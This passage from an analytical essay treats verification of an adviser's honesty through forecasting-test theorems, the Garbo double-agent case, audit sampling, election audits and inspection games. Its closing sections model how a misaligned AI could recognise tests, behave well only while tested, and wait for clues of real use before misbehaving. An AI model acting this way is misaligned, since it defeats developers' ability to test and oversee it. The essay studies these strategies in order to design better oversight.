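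Checking calibration on particular groups of days can expose a forecast that is calibrated overall. Suppose two dry days always follow two wet ones, and two wet days always follow two dry ones. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days. It fails on days that follow two dry ones, because those days are always wet. But Ehud Lehrer proved in 2001 that a forecaster can pass a whole list of such checks at once, and Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra extended this to checks that also depend on the forecasts. The list can even include every check that a computer program could carry out. Foster and Vohra point out that the forecasts are guaranteed eventually to match what has already happened, but not what happens next.

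Alvaro Sandroni generalised the problem beyond calibration in 2003. He considered any test that gives its verdict after a fixed number of days and is at least, say, 95% likely to pass a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. He proved that someone who knows nothing can also pass such a test with 95% probability, whatever the weather. For example, if the true chance of rain is 50%, a one-day test must pass a forecast of 50% whether or not it rains, because otherwise it would fail the expert at least half the time. Anyone who forecasts 50% will therefore pass.

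Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests the questioner might use and how likely each one is. Foster and Vohra explain that a random choice among tests that pass true experts is also a test that passes true experts, so the theorem still applies. Sandroni and Wojciech Olszewski later extended the result to tests that can run forever, provided that the tests use only the forecasts and the weather that followed, and that any rejection comes after a finite time. Shmaya then showed that the second condition isn't needed.

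Payments and fines alone don't screen out ignorant advisers either. In *A nonmanipulable test*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) imagine a questioner who pays experts for their theories and fines those whose theories fail a test. The questioner wants only real experts to accept this contract, but if ignorant experts can pass the test as reliably as real ones, both have reason to accept it.

### Catching the ignorant forecaster

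Olszewski and Sandroni avoided this problem by having the forecaster hand over a complete theory in advance, with a forecast for every possible history of the weather. The questioner can then use predictions about histories that never happened. A true expert is certain to pass their test, while any randomising forecaster will fail it on some sequences of weather. These are nearly all sequences in a technical sense that has little to do with probability. If the questioner has any finite number of hypotheses about how the weather works, an ignorant forecaster can still make passing almost certain under all of them. Tests of this kind may also take extremely long to expose an ignorant forecaster.

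Another solution is to rule out some theories beforehand. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) allows only theories in which the probability of a sequence of wet and dry days doesn't depend on their order, and constructs a test that an ignorant forecaster can't be sure of passing. But the test needs unlimited data, and ignorant forecasters can still pass with any finite amount.

Comparing forecasters is more practical. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) describes Feinberg and Stewart's cross-calibration test, which groups days by the combination of all the forecasts made and checks each forecaster within each group. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% looks well calibrated when tested alone. But if a rival correctly says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days, the test checks those days separately and shows that 50% is wrong for both. The likelihood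 ratio also distinguishes the two forecasters quickly. After ten days, the rival's forecasts give the observed weather a probability of 1, while the constant forecaster's give it 1 in 1,024. These comparisons depend on at least one forecaster being informed. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none is, several ignorant forecasters can each pass a test meant to identify the one who knows the truth.

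An ignorant forecaster may also lack the computing power to cheat. Foster and Vohra describe a test, by Lance Fortnow and Vohra, that reads the sequence of wet and dry days as a code for a large number followed by its possible factors. A forecaster fails by not giving a high probability to the correct factors when they appear. The questioner only has to multiply to check the factors, but an ignorant forecaster would have to factor large numbers to be sure of passing, and no publicly known method does that efficiently on ordinary computers.

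The example of weather that encodes factorisations is unrealistic, but it shows that the earlier theorems assume a forecaster with enormous computing power. In practice, the theorems support the narrower warning that a questioner should not treat calibration alone as a sign of knowledge.

A simpler remedy for known-answer checks is to demand definite answers. Someone guessing at 100 yes-or-no questions has about a 1 in 10^30 chance of getting them all right, and randomising the guesses doesn't improve those odds. Randomising works for forecasters because a test that must accept honest uncertainty also has to accept people who fake it.

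Even when results are definite, an ignorant adviser can earn a good track record if failures are rare. Foster and Vohra mention fund managers who use derivatives to earn steady returns while concealing the risk of a large loss. An unskilled manager who in effect sells insurance against a crash that has a 5% chance of happening each year has a 60% chance of ten good years in a row.

### Garbo

Juan Pujol García, a Spanish double agent in the Second World War, deceived the Germans first as an ignorant adviser and then as a well-informed one. In 1941 he persuaded German intelligence to send him to spy in Britain, but he went to Lisbon instead and made up his reports using a guidebook and other published sources. The reports contained some absurd mistakes, including a claim that men in Glasgow would do anything for a litre of wine, but the Germans continued to trust him. In 1942 MI5, the British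 security service, brought him to London and gave him the code name Garbo.

Garbo and his case officer, Tomás Harris, invented a network of 27 sub-agents and supplied the Germans with a mixture of fiction, harmless truths and valuable truths that came too late. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, Garbo wrote to report a convoy leaving the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked before the landings, but the British delayed it so that it arrived afterwards. The Germans regretted the delay and praised the report. One of the invented agents lived in Liverpool, where he could hardly have missed the preparations for the landings, so MI5 pretended that he had fallen ill and died, and placed a death notice in a local newspaper.

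The British used the same method on D-Day. They let Garbo send a warning shortly before troops reached the Normandy beaches on 6 June 1944, but the German radio operators in Madrid did not answer until hours later. Garbo complained bitterly about their negligence. Three days after the landings, he told the Germans that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais. They kept strong forces there for weeks, but fake radio traffic and dummy equipment supported the same story, so it is hard to say how much Garbo contributed. In July the Germans told him that he had won the Iron Cross.

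*The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats double agents as a resource, like cracked codes, that a government may lose by using. The government must decide whether to risk the resource now or save it for something more important. Garbo's handlers saved him for the invasion of France. Sobel's enemy harms his own interests when he tells the truth. Garbo's handlers avoided this harm by sending valuable information too late to be useful, and they still got credit for its accuracy.

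The Germans could have protected themselves by judging each report on what it enabled them to do when it arrived, instead of on whether it was true. The convoy letter would then have earned no credit. Known-answer checks also fare poorly on this test, because the questioner never needed the answer, and a misaligned adviser gives up as little by answering correctly as the British did by sending the letter.

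In other ways, a questioner using known-answer checks is better placed than the Germans were. Garbo chose what to report and when, whereas a questioner can set the questions, impose a deadline and count a late answer or a refusal as a failure. The British were also reading German intelligence's encrypted messages, so they could see which stories the Germans believed. Few advisers can see so clearly what the questioner believes. The Germans also had almost no independent way of observing southern England, and they did not limit how much one trusted source could influence where they kept their divisions.

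Comparing advisers with each other works well against ignorant forecasters, but comparing Garbo with other spies might have made things worse. His handlers knew the Allied plans, while an honest German agent in an English port would have had to guess at them from what he could see. Until June 1944, the handlers could have made Garbo look better informed than the honest agent.

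## What random audit sampling can show, and what known-answer checks lack

Like a questioner with 1,000 answers, financial auditors can't check everything, but they can draw a random sample from all of a company's invoices after it has closed its books. If the sample contains no errors, they can calculate how many the rest might plausibly contain, and the calculation doesn't depend on whether the company is honest.

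Suppose the adviser lies on 50 of the 1,000 questions, all outside the 100 with known answers. The known-answer check never catches it. Now suppose the questioner instead waits for all 1,000 answers, draws 100 of the questions at random and pays to settle them. The first draw misses the lies with probability 950/1,000, the second with probability 949/999, and so on down to 851/901 for the hundredth. Multiplied together, these give the adviser a 0.45% chance of escaping. In general, if K of N answers are false and the questioner draws n of them:

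Probability of missing every false answer = C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which applies when no item can be drawn twice.

Because the audited questions are drawn at random, the adviser can't steer its lies away from them. If it lies on 5% of all the questions, it will, on average, have lied on 5% of those drawn, however good it is at guessing what the questioner knows.

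### What a clean sample rules out

In practice the questioner doesn't know how many answers are false and must estimate the number from the sample. If a share r of a long list is false, n random draws miss every false answer with a probability of about (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By this "rule of three", if n random draws turn up no errors, the questioner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/n. After 100 draws without an error, the limit is 3%, or 30 of the 1,000 answers. The exact hypergeometric limit is 28. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

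The 95% describes the sampling method. If 30 or more answers were false, fewer than one random sample in 20 would contain no errors. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this adviser gave fewer than 30 false answers. That chance also depends on what the questioner had reason to believe beforehand.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule in the medical literature to 1975. Drug companies use it, as regulators require, to calculate an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial experienced. A side effect absent from a trial of 300 patients could still affect up to 1% of users. Because the limit depends on the size of the trial, it can make a side effect look more common than it is.

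Auditors use similar arithmetic. *AS 2315* is the sampling standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In one of the standard's examples, an auditor will tolerate failures, such as payments made without the required approval, in 5% of cases. The auditor can accept the company's procedure after finding no failures in 60 items, and 3/60 is 5%.

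### The sampling frame

These limits apply only to the sampling frame, the set of items the auditor draws from. In a known-answer check, the frame is the 100 questions with known answers. Checking all 100 removes any uncertainty about them but gives no statistical basis for conclusions about the other 900.

An auditor who samples a company's recorded debts may find errors in them, but will never find a debt the company left out. The PCAOB therefore tells auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items, such as payments the company made later. Likewise, sampling an adviser's statements can't reveal a warning that the adviser should have given and didn't.

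Auditors often divide a population into groups, or strata, and sample each separately. Under IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international standard on sampling, they can apply the results from one stratum only to that stratum. If 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value and the auditor samples only those items, the auditor needs separate evidence for the remaining 10% of the value, unless it is too small to matter. By the same reasoning, an adviser's perfect score on easy questions supports a conclusion only about how it answers easy questions.

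Questions that nobody can settle cause more trouble. If an auditor can't examine a selected item, perhaps because the company has lost the documents, and has no suitable alternative test, IAASA requires the auditor to count the item as an error. Suppose nobody can settle 300 of the 1,000 questions. A random sample of 100 will include about 30 of them, so a questioner who followed this rule would reject even a perfect adviser. The questioner can exclude the 300 before sampling, but the sample then provides no evidence about them.

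A random sample of this year's answers also doesn't cover next year's, when the stakes may be high enough for a patient, hostile adviser to start lying.

### One decisive lie

Small samples are good at catching frequent lies and bad at catching rare ones.

| False answers among 1,000 | Chance that a random 100 misses them all | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
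| 1 | 90% | 950 |
| 5 | 59% | 450 |
| 10 | 35% | 258 |
| 50 | 0.45% | 57 |

If every lie does about the same damage, a questioner may be able to tolerate a few undetected lies. Finding no errors in a random sample of 100 answers makes it unlikely that more than about 3% of all the answers are false, which also limits the likely damage. But if a single lie could bankrupt the questioner, a 3% limit is not enough, since one lie in 1,000 answers is a rate of only 0.1%.

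Auditors looking for something serious, such as fraud, sometimes use discovery sampling. They decide how many errors would be intolerable, draw enough items to have a good chance of finding at least one error if there are that many, and investigate further if they find one. The last column of the table gives the sample sizes for a 95% chance. To find a single lie that reliably, the questioner would have to settle 950 of the 1,000 questions independently, and would need the adviser for only the other 50.

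An error in the sample could still be an honest mistake. IAASA requires auditors to investigate the cause of each error and suggests looking for features that several errors share, such as a location or a type of transaction. Auditors can then examine every item with that feature. If three false answers in a sample all favoured the adviser's own product, the questioner could verify the adviser's answer to every question where that product had a competitor.

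Sampling weighted by value helps when the questioner knows which answers matter most. An auditor can draw individual euros at random from the invoice total and examine the invoice each one belongs to, which makes larger invoices more likely to be chosen. Suppose 1,000 questions have total stakes of €1 million, and one accounts for €50,000. A simple random sample of 100 questions has a 10% chance of including it, but 100 randomly drawn euros have a 99.4% chance of leading to it. The PCAOB also tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify the risk of relying on a sample. A questioner can likewise check each of the few answers that could be disastrous if wrong.

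Both methods require the questioner to know beforehand how much is at stake in each question. Auditors can start from the amounts in the books, but a €50,000 debt that a company has recorded as €50 would hardly ever be picked in a value-weighted sample. An adviser that helps decide which questions are important could hide a lie in much the same way, by describing a crucial question as minor.

### Answers first, dice afterwards

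Election officials in some American states use random samples to check the machines that count votes. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) describes the procedure. Officials draw paper ballots at random until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, and if they don't find that evidence, they count all the ballots by hand. The risk limit is the largest chance that they will stop before a full count when the reported result is wrong, whatever made it wrong, including fraud. With a limit of 10%, officials could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where he received 61.1% of the vote, by examining about 97 of the 13.7 million ballots.

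The records must be fixed before the sample is drawn, because someone who knows which ballots officials will examine can safely falsify the records of the others. Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, therefore advise officials to generate the random numbers only after they have irrevocably committed to the results. *MERGE* (2024) gives a mathematical guarantee that holds however an adversary distributes false records, provided the adversary commits to them before the draw.

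Lindeman and Stark describe an audit of the 2011 mayoral election in Merced, California. A researcher used software to read images of all 7,120 ballots, and his readings went online before the audit started so that anyone could check that they didn't change. Four people then contributed two digits each to a "seed", a starting number that a program used to calculate which ballots to examine. All 198 ballots in the sample matched the published readings.

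The questioner can do the equivalent by collecting all 1,000 answers in a form the adviser can't alter, and only then choosing which ones to check. The adviser can't recognise a check while answering, because nobody has chosen one yet. With known-answer checks, the questioner's existing knowledge determines the choice before the adviser answers.

If the questioner needs the answers one at a time, they can get a similar effect by rolling a ten-sided die after each answer and investigating that answer if the die shows zero. If an adviser lies 50 times, there is about a 0.5% chance that none of its lies will be investigated. But the questioner may act on several lies before investigating one.

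Choosing the sample late also means that officials have nothing to keep secret. In 2022, Pennsylvania officials catalogued the batches of ballots and rolled 20 ten-sided dice on a live webcast (Votebeat, 2022). In Orange County, California, members of the public help to roll the dice, and OC Vote's *Risk Limiting Audit Random Seed* explains how observers can reproduce the sample. Calandrino and colleagues warn that people can cheat with dice even in plain sight. They recommend combining numbers that several participants generate privately, so that one honest participant is enough to make the sample unpredictable.

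### What the draw cannot guarantee

Even a perfectly random sample is of little use if it is drawn from an inaccurate list. Election officials draw from a ballot manifest, which lists the batches of ballots and the number in each. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) notes that if officials don't know the total number of ballots, the audit may leave some out of consideration. Small errors can matter too. According to *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), the most efficient audits can lose their guarantee if the listed batch sizes are wrong by a proportion similar to the winner's margin.

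The paper ballots must also be genuine. Lindeman and Stark say an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has altered, added or lost ballots. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) describes separate "compliance audits" that look for this evidence in sources such as security records and chain-of-custody logs. A questioner likewise needs a source of truth that the adviser can't tamper with. For example, a random review of a surgeon's operations may not reveal the needless ones if the reviewers rely on notes the surgeon wrote.

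Auditors call this kind of failure nonsampling risk, and larger samples don't reduce it. The PCAOB notes that an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a serious misstatement by using the wrong procedure. In the SmartVault example, a questioner who judged the sampled answers by watching the predicted video would never expose the human simulator, even by checking every answer.

Random sampling works better for elections than for advice, because changing an election result usually takes many false records, while an adviser may need only one lie to do damage. By the researcher's count, the winner in Merced led by 192 votes. One false record can shift the margin by at most two votes, so at least 96 records would have to be wrong for him not to have won. A random sample of 198 ballots would miss all 96 about 7% of the time, which is within the audit's 10% risk limit.

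### What auditing standards require

The PCAOB and IAASA require auditors to give every item in the population a chance of selection. Known-answer checks don't meet this requirement because 900 of the 1,000 questions have no chance of being selected.

Both standards weaken the requirement by allowing "haphazard" selection, in which an auditor picks items without a fixed method. The auditor is supposed to avoid habits such as skipping documents that are hard to find or always choosing the first entry on a page. But nobody knows the probability of selecting any given item this way, so the hypergeometric formula and the rule of three don't apply. A company that has had the same auditor for years may also have noticed habits that the auditor is unaware of.

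The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISA 240 (Revised)* (2025), an edition of the international standard on fraud, requires auditors to include "an element of unpredictability" in what they do, when and how much. Its stated reason is that people who know the usual procedures may be better placed to conceal fraud. Auditors might, for example, visit a site unannounced or test accounts they would normally consider too small to matter. The standard also warns that procedures that work well for finding errors may not work for finding fraud. It applies to financial periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

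The standard lets the auditor judge how much unpredictability to use and sets no minimum probability of checking any item. Whether a given probability is high enough depends partly on how the company adapts to it, which is a question for game theory.

### Biased checks without a deceiver

Checking a convenient subset can give badly wrong results even when nobody intends to deceive. Doctors usually confirm a scan with a biopsy only if the scan looks abnormal, since a biopsy is unpleasant and costly. Begg and Greenes (1983) showed that leaving out patients with unconfirmed diagnoses can seriously bias estimates of a test's accuracy, a problem known as verification bias.

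Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example with 500 patients:

| Scan result | Biopsy found cancer | Biopsy found no cancer | No biopsy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 50 | 25 | 25 | 100 |
| Normal | 5 | 35 | 360 | 400 |

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan looked abnormal in 50 of the 55 with cancer, which suggests a sensitivity of 91%. It looked normal in 35 of the 60 without cancer, a specificity of 58%. But these figures leave out most patients with normal scans, because they had no biopsy.

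Begg and Greenes' correction uses the biopsied patients in each row to estimate the results for the whole row. Two-thirds of the biopsied patients with abnormal scans had cancer, which implies about 67 cases among all 100. One in eight of those with normal scans had it, which implies 50 cases among all 400. Before the correction, the scan seemed to catch nearly every cancer but raise many false alarms. After it, the estimated sensitivity is only 57%, or 67 of about 117 cancers, and the specificity is 91%.

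Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. A later review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The correction can change greatly with the results of very few patients. In Cronin and Vickers' example, the corrected sensitivity would rise from 57% to 77% if the biopsies had found two cancers instead of five among the patients with normal scans, and to 100% if they had found none. They cite a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which one missed case would have reduced to 70%.

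The correction also assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had biopsies are typical of those who didn't. Arifin and Yusof (2022), in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, explain that this holds if the decision to confirm a diagnosis depends only on the test result. If doctors also order biopsies because of other symptoms, statisticians can sometimes adjust for those symptoms. No such adjustment works for a selectively honest adviser that recognises every check, because its checked answers aren't typical of the rest.

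## Inspection games and tests the adviser cannot tell from real use

Audit arithmetic treats the number of lies as fixed. But an adviser that knows how often the questioner checks can work out whether a lie is worth the risk, and a questioner who expects this can check often enough that it isn't. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analysed an early one for the RAND Corporation. In it, the inspector can examine only a fixed number of items, such as products from a factory covered by an arms treaty or tremors that might be nuclear tests. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

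### How often to check

Suppose the adviser gains g from a lie that the questioner misses, loses b from one that the questioner catches, and gets zero for telling the truth. If the questioner checks each answer with probability p, and a check always exposes a lie, then a lie is worth on average:

(1 − p)g − pb

The adviser's expected gain from lying is zero when p = g/(g + b). If the questioner checks less often than that, the adviser gains on average by lying. If the gain g is €100 and the penalty b is €900, the threshold is 10%, so investigating an answer whenever a ten-sided die shows zero is just enough. If the penalty is only €100, the questioner has to check half the answers.

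Unreliable checks raise the threshold. If a check exposes a lie only half the time, the questioner needs twice as many checks. Punishing honest mistakes also raises the threshold, because it makes honesty less attractive. If an honest adviser would be wrong on a fifth of the checked answers and lose €900 each time, the threshold rises from 10% to about 12%.

Checking costs the questioner money too. Suppose each check costs €10 and catching a lie saves €200. If the questioner always checks, the adviser never lies, so the questioner would save money by stopping. But if the questioner stops, the adviser always lies, and checking becomes worthwhile again. Whatever fixed choices the two sides make, one of them would gain by changing, so the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies that leave nothing to chance.

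The game has an equilibrium in which both sides randomise. The questioner checks 10% of answers, which makes lying and honesty equally good for the adviser. The adviser lies on 5% of questions, which makes checking and not checking equally good for the questioner, since 5% of €200 is €10.

Each side's behaviour therefore depends on the other side's payoffs. Raising the penalty from €900 to €1,900 would halve the checking rate to 5% but leave the lying rate unchanged. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies inspection games to the oversight of AI, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It also cites laboratory experiments in which higher penalties reduced inspection, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts, so the equilibrium only roughly predicts what people do.

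In ticket inspection, a passenger who dodges a fare gains the fare if no inspector comes, and otherwise loses the fine minus the fare. The threshold is the fare divided by the fine, so with a €3 fare and a €60 fine, inspectors should check one passenger in 20. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, reports that the real figures in Munich roughly fitted this rule. In equilibrium, the fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before the inspectors reached them.

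### Checks the adviser can see coming

The threshold applies to each question separately. A questioner who checks only the 100 questions with known answers, out of 1,000, checks 10% of the answers, the same rate as with the die. But if the adviser can identify those 100, each lie among the other 900 earns it €100 at no risk. Raising the penalty to €1 million would change nothing, because a penalty can't deter lies on questions the adviser knows won't be checked.

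Within that set, the questioner should most often check the questions on which the adviser would gain most by lying. If the penalty for a detected lie is €900, deterring a lie worth €8,100 to the adviser requires a 90% chance of a check.

An adviser can also exploit knowing when the checks have run out. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises a game of Dresher's in which the inspector spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer period and the other side keeps count of those used. Suppose the questioner has one check for three questions, and the adviser plans a single lie, worth 1 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. The questioner's best plan is to use the check on the first question with probability 1/4, on the second with probability 1/4 and on the third with probability 1/2. The third question has a higher probability because an adviser that waits until then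 knows whether the questioner still has the check. Against this plan, the adviser gains 1/2 on average. If the questioner collected all three answers before picking one at random to check, the adviser would gain 1/3 on average.

### Announcing the odds, or announcing the place

In the equilibrium with a 5% lying rate, the questioner loses an average of €10 per question, whether it pays for a check or risks a lie. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) showed that an inspector can do better by announcing the odds of an inspection in advance. If the questioner promises to check slightly more than 10% of answers, and the adviser believes it, the adviser does best by never lying. The questioner then loses only the cost of the checks, about €1 per question. The adviser is hardly worse off, because its lies were earning it nothing on average.

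The adviser can't use the same tactic against the questioner. Maschler assumes that the inspected party has already promised to behave, so it cannot openly threaten to break that promise.

But the questioner's promise has to be binding. Once the adviser is honest, every check costs €10 and finds nothing, which tempts the questioner to stop. An adviser that foresees this will go back to lying. Von Stengel suggests that the inspector use a "roulette wheel" or another device whose odds the other side can verify. The public dice rolls used in election audits would work. Maschler had already found that when the number of inspections is limited, a party planning a single violation complies as long as any inspections remain. Von Stengel shows that a party planning several violations does the same, and starts cheating as soon as the inspections run out.

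Maschler's inspector announces how likely an inspection is but not where it will happen. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, considers when to announce the place as well. If the police can watch 10 miles of a 100-mile road at a time and keep their positions secret, drivers face a 10% chance of a fine everywhere. Secrecy is the best policy if a 5% chance is enough to slow drivers down. If it takes a 20% chance, secret patrols slow nobody down. The police would then do better to announce which 10 miles they are watching, and better still to announce a 50-mile stretch and patrol it at random, which gives drivers a 20% chance of a fine along half the road.

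Police can also concentrate their efforts at certain times. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) show that the best strategy can include occasional periods of intense policing, and they find support for their theory in Belgian traffic data.

Lazear's main subject is school examinations. He concludes that teachers should tell pupils who find learning difficult exactly what the test will cover, because a small chance of a question on any given topic may not be enough to make them study it. Vaguer guidance works better for more able pupils.

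This argument doesn't justify known-answer checks. A pupil who studies only the announced chapters still learns those chapters, but a questioner who gets honest answers only to the 100 questions with known answers learns nothing new. The argument is more useful to a questioner who can pay to settle some questions afterwards. If the threshold is 20% and the budget covers 100 checks, the questioner can name 500 of the 1,000 questions, check a random fifth of those answers and rely on the rest. The questioner would have to do without the adviser on the other 500 questions.

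### When the only sanction is not to use the adviser

All of this relies on a penalty, and nobody can fine an AI model. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, consider a developer whose only power over an AI is to decide whether to deploy it, meaning to put it to real use. In each task the AI takes either a good action, which the developer wants, or a bad one, which a misaligned AI prefers. The payoffs are:

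| Outcome | Developer | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| The developer doesn't deploy the AI | 0 | 0 |
| The AI takes the good action in real use | G | −1 |
| The AI takes the bad action in real use | −1 | R |

The AI's actions in a test have no direct value to either side. A misaligned AI that can recognise tests will therefore take the good action in all of them and the bad action in real use. An aligned AI would also pass, so the tests cannot distinguish the two.

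Now suppose that tests look exactly like real use and that the AI can't remember earlier tasks. Developers can arrange the second condition for software by running identical copies side by side, or by restoring the same starting state before each task. Because the AI can't distinguish one occasion from another, it has to take the good action with the same probability, x, on all of them. If the developer deploys it only after N good actions in N tests, a misaligned AI can expect:

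x^N [(1 − x)R − x]

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the bracket is what deployment is then worth to it. If x is 1, the AI always passes but has to take the good action in real use, which it likes less than not being deployed. If x is 0, it never passes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best compromise:

x = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1)

With R = 1 and three tests, x is 3/4 × 1/2, or 37.5%, so the AI passes all three about 5% of the time.

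The slip rate, which the sceptics' theorems do not specify, is 1 − x in this model. It is lower for an AI that gains more from the bad action. If R is 99 and the developer runs 300 tests, the slip rate is about 1.3%, and the AI has a 1.8% chance of passing them all. A developer who initially estimated a 20% chance of misalignment would lower that estimate to about 0.5% after a perfect score.

Even an AI with an enormous R can't pass reliably. It takes the bad action about once in every N + 1 occasions, hoping to hit the real one, and its chance of passing is at most 50% with one test and about 37% with many. The number of real tasks doesn't affect x if the AI's gains from them simply add up, because multiplying the bracket by 10,000 doesn't change the best compromise.

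Chen and colleagues assume that the AI sticks to the plan it would have chosen in advance. In game theory, however, forgetful players may want to change their plan halfway through even though they have learned nothing new, depending on how they reason about where they are in the game.

### Screening, disciplining and keeping promises

Tests of this kind can screen out misaligned AIs before deployment and make those that pass behave better afterward. In the example with three tests, a misaligned AI that passed would still take the good action 37.5% of the time in real use, because it wouldn't know that the tests were over.

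Sometimes a disciplined AI is worth deploying even if the developer knows it is misaligned. Suppose G is 1 and R is 3. The developer benefits if the AI takes the good action more than half the time, and the AI benefits if it does so less than 75% of the time. The developer can therefore run a very large number of tests and promise to deploy any AI that takes the good action in, say, 74% of them. A misaligned AI will aim just above 74%, and the developer will gain nearly 0.5 from deploying it. If 20% of AIs are misaligned, the developer gets an average of almost 0.9, compared with 0.8 from perfect screening. Such a bargain is possible whenever R × G is more than 1. If a single bad action would be ruinous, G is tiny by comparison, so the developer should normally aim to screen out misaligned AIs instead.

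The bargain works only if the developer commits to rejecting an AI that scored 70%, even though it would still be worth deploying. If AIs expect the developer to relent, a misaligned one will behave worse, until deploying it gains the developer nothing. Chen and colleagues prove that a developer who cannot make binding promises never does better than perfect screening. Screening doesn't need a promise, because the developer already wants to deploy the AI after enough good actions and to reject it after a bad one.

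This changes if the adviser can remember earlier tests, as a human would. The developer can still create uncertainty by secretly drawing the number of tests at random, say from 0 to 99, and deploying the AI afterwards if it has taken only good actions. A misaligned AI with nothing to gain by waiting takes the bad action at the first opportunity, and the developer catches it 99 times out of 100. But when the draw is zero, the developer has to deploy the AI untested. A developer who considers that too dangerous will run a test instead, and an AI that expects this can tell that its first task is a test. Chen and colleagues show that if the developer cannot commit to a testing plan, testing an AI with a perfect memory leaves the developer no better off than deciding on the initial estimate alone.

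These results assume that a misaligned AI would rather not be deployed than take the good action. If it gains even a little from being deployed and behaving well, the tests may never expose it, but they can make it behave well. Suppose it values a good action in real use at 1 and a bad one at 10. With nine or more tests, its best plan is to take the good action every time, so it stays misaligned but behaves well for as long as it can't tell when it is in real use.

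### Clues that never appear in tests

No test looks exactly like real use, so Chen and colleagues also let the AI see clues about whether it is being tested. They show in Proposition 3 that the developer can still screen as reliably as they like by running enough tests, provided that every clue has at least some minimum chance of appearing in any test.

The proof assumes that the AI aims to gain from deployment. If it behaved well after every clue, deployment would be a loss to it, so after at least one clue it must take the bad action with a probability of at least 1/(R + 1). If R is 1 and that clue appears in 1% of tests, the AI takes the bad action in at least 0.5% of all tests. Its chance of passing every test is then at most 22% over 300 tests and at most 0.7% over 1,000.

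An appendix to the paper works out the case of a single clue that points either to a test or to real use and is right with a given probability. The AI always takes the good action when the clue points to a test. If there are only a few tests, it always takes the bad action when the clue points to real use. With R = 1, their formulas give these chances that a misaligned AI passes every test:

| How often the clue is right | 3 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
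|---|---|---|---|
| No clue | 5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 99% | 97% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 90% | 37% |
| Always | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A developer can make up for fairly good clues by running more tests, but can do nothing about perfect ones.

Some clues that an AI is in real use may never appear in tests. A test written in March can't contain the news from April. A simulated bank can't produce a payment that shows up in the records of real banks, and a tester can't forge a digital signature without the key. An AI that waits for such a clue before misbehaving can behave perfectly in any number of tests. The developer can't easily rule out such clues, because that would require knowing everything the AI might notice. Developers can still make tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*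 (2026) reports that giving a simulated test the same software surroundings as real use narrows the gap between them. A later section covers how well AI models can still tell the two apart.

The condition in Proposition 3 is stricter than necessary. In another appendix, Chen and colleagues consider an unmistakable sign of real use that never appears in tests. Screening still works if the sign appears in less than 1/(R + 1) of real tasks, which is 10% when R is 9. An AI that misbehaved only when it saw the sign would then gain 9 on fewer than one real task in ten and lose 1 on each of the others, so it would do better to avoid deployment.

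But this defence works only if the AI gives something up by behaving well. Many misaligned advisers would have no reason to lie about most questions, so they would lose nothing by answering them truthfully. Such an adviser can wait for an unmistakable sign, however rare, as the enemy in Sobel's model waits for the stakes to rise. The assumption that good behaviour requires a sacrifice therefore seems the weakest point in applying the model to advice.

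Chen and colleagues add that the developer has to be able to simulate the task and judge whether the AI did it well, and that the most valuable tasks may be the hardest to simulate or judge. A questioner can therefore write tests that resemble the hard questions only if some hard questions already have known answers.

### Treating a safety test as a game

These three researchers also worked on *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025), which applies this reasoning to AI testing in general. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues argue that tests will stop being informative about advanced AIs unless test designers allow for an AI that understands its situation and plans accordingly. They recommend using game theory to examine safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause unacceptable harm.

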